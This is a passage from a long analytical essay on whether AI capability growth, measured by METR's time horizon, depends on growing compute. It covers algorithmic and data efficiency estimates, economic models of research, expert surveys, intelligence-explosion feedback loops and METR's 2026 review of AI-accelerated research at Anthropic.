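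Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, so they may have overestimated progress without compute growth when they put it at more than half the current pace. If half of the 0.3 units a year they estimated depended on growing compute, about 0.15 would remain, a little over a quarter of the actual pace. By their formula, the time horizon would then double about every 15 months. That would still be fast enough for Harris's argument, provided researchers kept finding improvements.

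Fixed compute could make that harder. Researchers who cannot run large experiments may miss scale-dependent improvements that look unimpressive in small ones, and may waste time on ideas that disappoint when scaled up. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Forethought also gives a reason for optimism. Researchers have only recently been able to train models at today's largest scales, so they may not yet have found many of the improvements that work there. They could keep looking for them even if compute stopped growing now. How quickly they found improvements at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide to what they might find at a scale hundreds of millions of times larger.

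### How much came from better data

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count better training data as well as better algorithms. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data account for most of the gain. One of his points, as Ho reports it, is that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully processed and often artificial text suited to the tasks they want models to do. Millidge thinks algorithms themselves have recently contributed more, for example through reinforcement learning and changes in network design.

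Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of old and new recipes with old and new text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Using the newest text and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, the combined gain was much less than the product of the separate gains, about 44-fold. The yearly rate was also well below the historical estimate of threefold. Patel and Han give several possible reasons, including their small scale and their use of ten fairly easy tests. They also left out data written by experts or other models, which developers now use widely.

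Better data could keep improving AI even if computing power stopped growing. However, most of the text collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and Patel and Han note that selecting from a fixed archive can improve the data only so far. Careful selection may also help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. Patel and Han add that better recipes may have been valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit the two could not measure with their small runs.

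### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was much more capable, though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI has reported. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. The 0.56 difference is about a year's progress at the usual rate. If k has their average value, a developer would need about 28 times as much compute (e^(0.56/0.168)) to make the same advance through compute alone.

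OpenAI therefore made a large advance without a larger training run. This is evidence against the view that each new generation of models needs more training compute than the one before. Scale-dependent gains alone also do not explain the advance well, because those gains grow with the size of the training run.

Part of the advance came from compute that the comparison leaves out. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, which GPT-4.5 was not trained to do, so GPT-5 uses more compute for each difficult question. If reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, as estimated for early reasoning models, accounting for it would reduce the factor of 28 to about three. OpenAI may also have used larger models to help train smaller ones. Ho thinks there is some chance that it partly distilled o3, a reasoning model released between the two, from GPT-4.5.

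OpenAI's researchers probably also had more compute for experiments. If the company's research compute kept doubling about every seven months, as the figures from Whitfill and colleagues imply, OpenAI had about 70% more when it released GPT-5 than when it released GPT-4.5. We can't tell from this comparison whether the company would have found the same improvements without the extra compute. A proper test would need a leading developer whose total compute, including compute for experiments and for answering users, stayed flat for several years.

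## Models and expert estimates of a slowdown in computing

No leading developer has held its compute constant, so estimates of a slowdown's effects have to come from mathematical models or expert judgement. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The model rests on two equations and one strong assumption about research.

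### From compute to the time horizon

The model uses these quantities:

- Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability.
- C is the compute a developer uses for training.
- E is the compute it uses for experiments.
- A is algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies training compute to give effective compute.
- t is time in years.

The first equation is

Y = F(A × C).

It means that the time horizon depends only on effective training compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how research improves efficiency:

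dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^λ

Economists use equations of this form to describe how research produces ideas. The constant λ sets how strongly the pace of research responds to compute for experiments, and b sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If b is 1, the same experiments add the same amount to A every year, but if b is larger, they add less each year. The constant k sets the overall pace.

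Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, k × E^λ ÷ A^b. While compute for experiments grows exponentially, this rate corrects itself. If efficiency grows too fast, A^b outruns E^λ and growth slows, and if it grows too slowly, the opposite happens. Writing g for a growth rate, efficiency settles at

g_A = (λ/b) × g_E.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at present rates most of this adjustment takes months rather than years. They then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the developer's research compute, so that both grow at its rate g. Combining the equations gives

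g_Y = e × (1 + λ/b) × g,

where e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. In the model this is possible only if e was constant, which makes F a power law. If F stays the same power law, halving g halves g_Y.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate doubles the doubling time. OpenAI's compute doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. At half that rate, compute and the time horizon would each double every 14 months, or grow 1.8-fold a year.

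Two steady trends cannot show that one causes the other, so the causal claim depends on the equations. The historical charts would look the same if efficiency had improved steadily for some other reason, such as a growing number of researchers. In that case, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by only about a quarter, because compute and better methods contributed about equally to effective compute by the paper's estimates.

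### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If F is a power law, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models with the same training methods, and the slope should be the same for different methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also used METR's tasks, though they ran these less carefully than METR usually does.

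This gave 30 data points. A single slope explained most of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The larger models therefore had less text per parameter, while that ratio probably varied less among the models METR had tested. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, according to the Chinchilla formula. This raised R² to 0.949.

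The estimated slope of log time horizon against log training compute is 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon through training compute alone takes about 4.6 times as much compute.

The results fit the theory over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they come from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. A curve whose slope falls as compute rises fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. The test also concerns only the first equation, so it provides no evidence on whether better methods depend on compute for experiments, which is the more disputed part of the model.

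### The projected delay

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI because the most data was available on its compute and time horizons. They estimated its past spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into operations by guessing at which chips it had and how fully it used them. For future spending, they used OpenAI's own forecasts up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly.

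With the slowdown, an AI system with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter at any given date, so it needs more doublings after the slowdown begins to reach one month. For example, if each doubling takes 14 months instead of seven, a target five doublings away is delayed by about three years, and a target ten doublings away by about six.

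The delays are longer if returns to compute diminish. A curve with diminishing returns fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and it delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if they increase.

A developer could slightly reduce the slowdown by moving chips from experiments to training. If training now takes a tenth of research compute, as the paper assumes in one version of the forecast, and λ/b is 0.95, an estimate it cites for OpenAI, then the best split in the model is about half for training and half for experiments. Switching to that split would eventually make the time horizon about 1.6 times as long, which is less than one doubling, and a developer could do it only once.

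### How 2026 compares

The time horizon has grown faster than the model projected. At the more recent pace of a doubling about every four months, a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 would reach one working month in May 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. For 80% reliability, METR's curve gives a horizon of four hours in April 2026 if its steepness is 1. At the same pace, that horizon would reach a working month around the start of 2028. Both dates depend on horizons that METR's current tasks cannot measure reliably.

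OpenAI's spending on compute has not slowed either, and still grows about threefold a year according to Epoch AI's figures. If this continues past 2028, the projected slowdown will start later. To allow for such changes, the researchers published an online tool that projects the time horizon over time for any path of future compute or spending.

The same figures allow a rough check of the model. If spending triples each year and each dollar buys 49% more computing, compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. If the time horizon still grew at the same rate as compute, this would explain only about a third of the speed-up in its doubling time from seven months to four. OpenAI's total spending also pays for answering users, so its research compute may have grown faster than its total compute. But progress may also have come from factors the model leaves out, such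 as new uses of reinforcement learning or AI systems that help with research.

### What if researchers are the constraint?

The second equation has no term for research labour because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, and that more labour, human or artificial, would not help. This assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems keep improving their own software without more compute. The researchers say that their model is accurate only until such a loop begins, if one ever does.

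They also consider a version in which research depends on a mixture of compute and labour L:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

They cite an estimate that α is about 0.67 for OpenAI, which gives labour twice the weight of compute in research. With that value, halving the growth of compute still slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% before. This is partly because training needs compute whatever happens in research. OpenAI's staff has also grown only about 1.6-fold a year, so labour has contributed much less growth than compute despite its larger weight. The researchers add that a developer short of money would probably hire fewer people too.

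A survey of academic and industry researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports giving labour a large weight. More respondents named talent than compute as important to their projects' success and as a limit on which projects they pursue. But people who train the largest models may face different limits from researchers in general.

The result would change if research labour grew much faster. With the numbers above, labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to make up fully for halving the growth of compute. No company can hire people at that rate for long, so the extra labour would have to come from AI. This calculation assumes that labour can replace compute as smoothly as the formula allows, even when researchers have far more ideas than they can test.

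### If compute stopped growing

Whitfill and colleagues study slower growth in compute, not a complete stop. What follows is an inference from their equation, not a result of theirs. If E stays constant, multiplying both sides of the original research equation by b × A^(b−1) gives

d(A^b)/dt = b × k × E^λ.

Everything on the right is now constant, so A^b grows linearly with time. Let efficiency start at 1 and grow at a rate r when compute stops growing. Then

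A(t) = (1 + b × r × t)^(1/b).

If training compute also stays constant, the time horizon is

Y(t) = Y₀ × (1 + b × r × t)^(e/b).

Progress therefore slows from exponential growth to growth as a power of time. The time horizon still eventually passes any finite length, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and uses the slope of 0.454. Its value for r is based on the paper's estimate that efficiency was growing about 3.5-fold a year, so r is 1.265, the natural logarithm of that factor.

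| Value of b | First doubling | Second doubling | One working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | After 1.8 years | After 5.7 years | After 19 years |
| 1 | After 2.8 years | After 16 years | After about 140 years |
| 2 | After 8 years | After about 180 years | After about 12,000 years |

At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach a working month in about two years. The horizon keeps growing without limit in all three rows, which satisfies Harris's argument, but it reaches a working month within most people's lifetimes only in the first row.

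The estimate of 0.95 for λ/b hints at which row is closest. If doubling the compute for experiments doubles the pace of research, λ is 1 and b is about 1.05, close to the middle row. If simultaneous experiments partly duplicate one another, λ is lower, so b is also lower and the waits are shorter.

These waits are much longer than those implied by Ho, Denain and colleagues, who estimated a doubling about every seven and a half months from progress at fixed training compute. Their calculation assumes that methods improve by the same percentage every year, but in the model this happens only if compute for experiments keeps growing.

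Growth as a power of time has no limit, but efficiency may have one, because every task presumably takes some minimum amount of computing. If methods could become only 100 times as efficient, the time horizon could grow about eightfold, from 16 hours to about 130, and would never reach a working month. If they could become 1,000 times as efficient, it could grow 23-fold, well past a working month. Hippke's chess experiment put the total contribution of better algorithms between 100-fold and 1,000-fold, though that is weak evidence of how much language models can still improve.

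The table also assumes that compute stops growing completely. If budgets stayed flat but price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, compute would double every 21 months. Under the basic model, the time horizon would double at the same rate and reach a working month in about six years, compared with more than a century without better chips.

A growing staff could have a similar but weaker effect. In the version with labour, if compute stopped growing but staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, efficiency growth would settle at about 35% a year, and the time horizon would double about every five years. Progress would then be exponential without any growth in compute, but it would require exponential growth in staff. At that rate, after about 30 years a company of 5,000 people would need more employees than there are people on Earth today.

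### What AI researchers estimated

For the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, asked machine learning researchers how past progress would have changed with less of each input. Each researcher received three of five questions, chosen at random. They estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected over the past decade if there had been less of a given input, using whatever idea of progress seemed natural to them.

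| Input | Imagined change | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much | 71 | 30% |
| Cost of computing hardware | A 5-fold fall instead of a 20-fold fall | 64 | 50% |
| Training data | Half as much effort to make datasets larger and more available | 71 | 40% |
| Funding | Half as much | 68 | 40% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 59 | 50% |

The median for hardware is close to the result of Whitfill's model, in which halving the growth in compute halves progress. But the question was about the cost of hardware, and developers' compute grew mainly because they spent more. Applied to OpenAI's compute since 2018, the model implies that if costs had fallen 5-fold over ten years instead of 20-fold, growth in the time horizon would have been only about 12% slower with the same spending. The researchers may have assumed that people would also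 have spent less on computing if it had been more expensive. They may also have had a different kind of progress in mind, since the time horizon measure did not exist in 2016.

The five answers are hard to compare because the hardware question involves roughly halving a growth rate, while the questions about researchers and funding involve halving an amount. In the model, a developer that always had half as much compute would be about seven months behind, whereas one whose compute grew at half the rate for a decade would miss half of that decade's doublings. The inputs also overlap, because funding pays for researchers, hardware and data. Multiplying the medians as if they were independent would imply that halving all five inputs removes 94% of the progress.

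AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the questions almost word for word, except that the hardware question referred to "the last n years" instead of the last ten. AI Impacts asked them again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that respondents to the 2023 survey expected the largest loss from a smaller fall in hardware costs, and the smallest losses from halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress. In 2016, halving algorithmic progress had tied for the largest expected loss. The 2023 survey took place before reasoning models appeared, so it does not reflect the gains from training models to reason.

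Grace and colleagues concluded that all five inputs had contributed substantially, and that the fairly even answers were evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. But individual answers varied widely, and far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, which made the researchers suspect that some had misunderstood the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025 and left the question out of their main results on AI progress.

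A larger sample does not solve this problem. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working email addresses, and most questions went to only some of them. Small changes in wording also had large effects on other answers. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who instead gave the chance by particular years implied 34 years.

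People also find it hard to estimate such effects in their own work. METR (2026) cites a study from early 2025 in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. That study had measured times to compare with the estimates, but nobody can rerun a decade of AI research with half the computing. The answers to AI Impacts' question therefore show what researchers believe about the inputs, but they are weak evidence of how much a slowdown in computing would reduce AI progress.

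About 51% of the experts surveyed in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) thought that unlimited compute would at least double the rate of progress in AI research. The rest expected a smaller effect or none, which makes sense only if something other than compute, such as a shortage of good ideas, would soon limit progress. In Whitfill's model, by contrast, unlimited compute would give an unlimited time horizon.

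The experts in that survey also gave a probability of more than 75% that compute for the largest training runs would keep growing roughly elevenfold a year for ten years. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, had measured that pace in 2018. Since 2020, training compute has grown only about fivefold a year, yet the time horizon has grown faster since 2024 than before.

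## Evidence on AI systems speeding up AI research

Whitfill and colleagues expect their model to fail if AI systems start improving their own software without more compute. Research done by AI might then replace some or all of the growth in chips and budgets. In autumn 2026 METR looked for signs of this at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. However, Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so the finding does not show what would have happened with fixed compute.

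### Software, chip design and chip production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines into three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design or chip production. They expect AI to take over software research first, because it needs no physical work and AI companies already have the data. They expect chip design to follow, and chip production to come last because it needs capable robots.

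| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% | A further 10⁶-fold |
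| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | A further 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The probabilities are judgements that leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The software figure of 10¹³ is also very uncertain, and far above the 1,000-fold maximum that Hippke found in chess.

Only the software loop could keep AI improving on a fixed stock of computers. The other two loops would supply more compute, so they would restore exponential growth in inputs rather than make it unnecessary. They could also raise the limit on spending set by the size of the world economy, because robots that build factories, mines and more robots would make the economy grow faster.

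### Returns to research

More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and these can improve the software further. But improvements also get harder to find. The outcome depends on a number usually called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If both quantities start at 1, then

software efficiency = (total research effort)ʳ.

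The table below compares an r of 2 with an r of 0.5. It assumes that AI does all the research, the hardware never changes, and the first AI workforce needs 12 months to match all previous research effort. Each round doubles the total research effort, and the improved software comes into use at the end of the round. Software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast.

| Round | Length if r = 2 | Efficiency afterwards | Length if r = 0.5 | Efficiency afterwards |
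|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 4 times | 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 6 months | 16 times | 17 months | 2 times |
| 3 | 3 months | 64 times | 24 months | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 256 times | 34 months | 4 times |

The second round takes twice as much research as the first. With an r of 2, the workforce is now four times as fast and finishes the round in half the time, but with an r of 0.5, it is only 1.4 times as fast and takes longer than it did in the first round. After four rounds, software is 256 times as efficient with an r of 2 and four times as efficient with an r of 0.5. The four rounds take less than two years in the first case and a little over seven in the second.

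A weak loop slows down but does not stop. If improvements were used immediately instead of at the end of each round, efficiency in the second case would grow by a constant amount every year. This linear growth would still be enough for Harris's argument, but reaching the 10,000-fold target used earlier would take more than 20,000 years, compared with just under two years with an r of 2.

In practice, the strong loop would be delayed because its fourth round lasts only six weeks, half the time it takes to train a new model. Developers can improve a trained model faster, for example by fine-tuning it, but they cannot shorten every round indefinitely.

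Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and colleagues cite a range of 0.8 to 3.5 from Epoch AI, covering several areas of AI. They also cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If r were 1.2, the first four rounds would take 12, 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. The loop would speed up so gradually that reaching the 10,000-fold target would take a little over six years. In Whitfill and colleagues' research equation, r corresponds to λ/b, and they cite a value of 0.95 for OpenAI, just below the threshold of 1.

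### Whether ideas get too hard to find

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is an early attempt to estimate how much a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking. Yudkowsky looked for an answer in human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but people can do far more than three or four times as much. He concluded that returns to better minds do not diminish sharply. This evidence is hard to interpret, because people owe much of their advantage to knowledge that earlier generations passed on, and the first humans with modern brains did not have advanced technology.

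In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence would grow faster and faster for a long time. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest step in a process limits how much the whole can speed up, and that physical limits eventually stop growth. He also points out that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance. Like Walsh, he could be right even if AI slowly becomes superhuman.

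Both sides can appeal to the history of chips. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which supports Thorstad's point about ideas. But that is only a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. Davidson and colleagues report a similar figure for computing speed per dollar.

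An r of about five is far above the threshold. If chip designers had been programs running on their own chips, their number could have grown by a factor of about three million, roughly as fast as chip density, instead of by a factor of 18. A feedback loop can therefore continue even if ideas become harder to find every year, as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

This comparison overstates the strength of a loop in which AI replaces only the thinking, because chip companies also needed laboratories, machines and factories, which a program cannot copy. Davidson and colleagues expect the figure to be lower for intellectual work alone, and to fall further as chips approach physical limits, though probably still above 1.

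In a 2025 Forethought report on automating AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought it plausible that AI could set off accelerating progress through software alone. Their case is weaker than the one for chips because measured returns to software research are much closer to 1 than returns to chip research, and because it depends on whether AI researchers can make enough progress with the experiments their computers can run.

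### The compute bottleneck

If AI multiplies the number of researchers by a hundred while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a hundredth as much compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

research speed = (½Lᵖ + ½Eᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ.

Here L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, both relative to today's level. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. For simplicity, the formula gives them equal weight at the start.

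If labour grows a hundredfold and compute does not grow at all, research becomes about 35 times as fast when σ is 2.6. When σ is 0.5, it becomes slightly less than twice as fast, and no amount of labour can raise it above that factor of two. When σ is zero, extra labour does not speed up research.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to estimate σ in two ways, with conflicting results. When they counted all the compute a company used for research, σ was about 2.6, which would mean that labour can replace compute fairly well. Their other estimate accounted for the growth of the largest models, since a test at that scale now needs far more compute than it used to. There σ was about zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace compute at all.

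The two results differ because companies' research budgets and their largest models grew together. A company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many small experiments, but if its largest model also needs ten times the compute, it can run no more full-sized ones than before. Which estimate is better therefore depends on whether researchers need small experiments or full-sized ones. The data come from only a few companies, so they are not enough to settle that question.

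Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could adapt by choosing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale. Smaller experiments would work for finding improvements that help models of every size, but less well for finding those whose benefits depend on scale.

### Gains measured while compute was growing

Scale-dependent improvements also make r harder to estimate. Researchers often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This estimate is too high for a company with fixed hardware if part of the efficiency gain came from larger training runs.

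Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection that some algorithmic gains depend on scale, but thinks the effect is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts (a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters at a time) might give a 1.1-fold gain in compute efficiency at an early scale and a fourfold gain once training runs are much larger. An analyst who measured the gain after compute had grown 1,000-fold would greatly overestimate what the design could do on fixed hardware.

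Davidson guesses that AI companies compare models over much shorter periods. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could instead test the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold.

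On a logarithmic scale, the corrected gain is about a quarter smaller, and so is the estimate of r. If r were 2, it would fall to about 1.5 and the loop would still accelerate, but if it were 1.2, it would fall to about 0.9 and the loop would fade. Even a small correction could change whether the loop accelerates, because the best estimate is so close to the threshold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to replace his invented numbers.

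### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Estimates of r come mostly from periods when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers evidence from a company whose researchers already use AI heavily. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, benchmark scores and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

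The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

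Part of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi notes that without these models, one could describe the record as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The distinction matters because one discovery could explain a single jump, but a lasting increase in pace needs a cause that persists.

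The estimated speed-up also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the alternative estimates, which range from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

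Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Anthropic's models now do so well on many of its benchmarks that the scores have little room to rise. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any return to a normal pace look like acceleration. But METR also saw some evidence that growth had recently sped up further, and that the index sometimes rose by less than the models' practical usefulness.

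### What compute was doing

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This does not show that AI can progress at this pace, or at all, without growing compute. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a discussion of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, Rodriguez says that Anthropic was definitely using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year.

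The estimates of Ho, Denain and colleagues give a rough idea of how much progress might remain without growth in training compute. Suppose that, as in their data, this growth accounted for about 45% of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and better methods and data for the other 55%. If the total pace then rose from 1 to 1.9 and compute still contributed 0.45, the contribution of better methods and data rose from 0.55 to 1.45.

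If training compute had then stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same rate, Anthropic would still have progressed 1.45 times as fast as before the speed-up. If half the gain from better methods depended on growing compute, it would have progressed about 0.7 times as fast as before. Either pace would still bring substantial progress within a few years. But this calculation covers only training compute, not the chips Anthropic needs to run experiments and the AI systems that help its researchers.

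AI systems need compute to do research. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, says that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their own AI systems as ordinary users do. A company that is buying more chips can quickly run more AI systems as researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, it would have to divert some from customers or experiments, or make its models need less compute to run. Some of the speed-up from AI could therefore depend on a growing supply of compute, even if training compute grew no faster.

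METR thought a clear speed-up would be surprising because AI progress has relied on growing compute and has had diminishing returns, so doubling the pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. It now thinks AI labour is probably that input. It found no sign that shortages of training or experiment compute, data or new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. However, its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

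That finding counts somewhat against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which labour cannot replace compute at all. If that estimate were right, a large increase in AI labour should have had little effect unless compute for experiments had grown quickly too. Outsiders cannot check how quickly that compute grew. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned review of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

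### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. At 80%, AI would have added about 0.7 of the old pace if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, about 0.3 under the estimate of 1.4, and less than 0.1 under the lowest estimate, 1.1.

AI was probably less important at the start of the speed-up. METR says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic also credited people with the unusually large advance in Mythos Preview. According to Rodriguez, METR reasoned that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

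Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. This was twice the gain employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The METR study from early 2025 found that people had greatly overestimated such gains. If the employees were right, something other than their productivity must limit research, since Anthropic's overall progress only doubled.

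Records of written code avoid some of the problems with self-reports. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce under every economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree. AI systems may write longer code than people do, and even good code speeds up research only as far as coding was holding it back.

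METR was told that AI mainly helped people with their research and did not yet do it alone. Without people, it could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". Any steps that people still have to do limit the pace. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research could go at most twice as fast. If people had to do only a tenth, it could go up to ten times as fast. A small increase in automation could therefore speed up research a lot when AI already does most of the work.

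Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence because Anthropic could redact anything not public. It removed most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own. In August, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms. Outsiders can check these records, but they leave out improvements that companies keep secret.

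### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had already set itself a threshold for this kind of speed-up, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

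In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it was less definite and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, although it thought its central estimate more likely too high than too low. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

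McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the company said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The filing therefore shows what Anthropic expects, but adds little to METR's measurements of what has already happened.

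### Whether a faster pace will sustain itself

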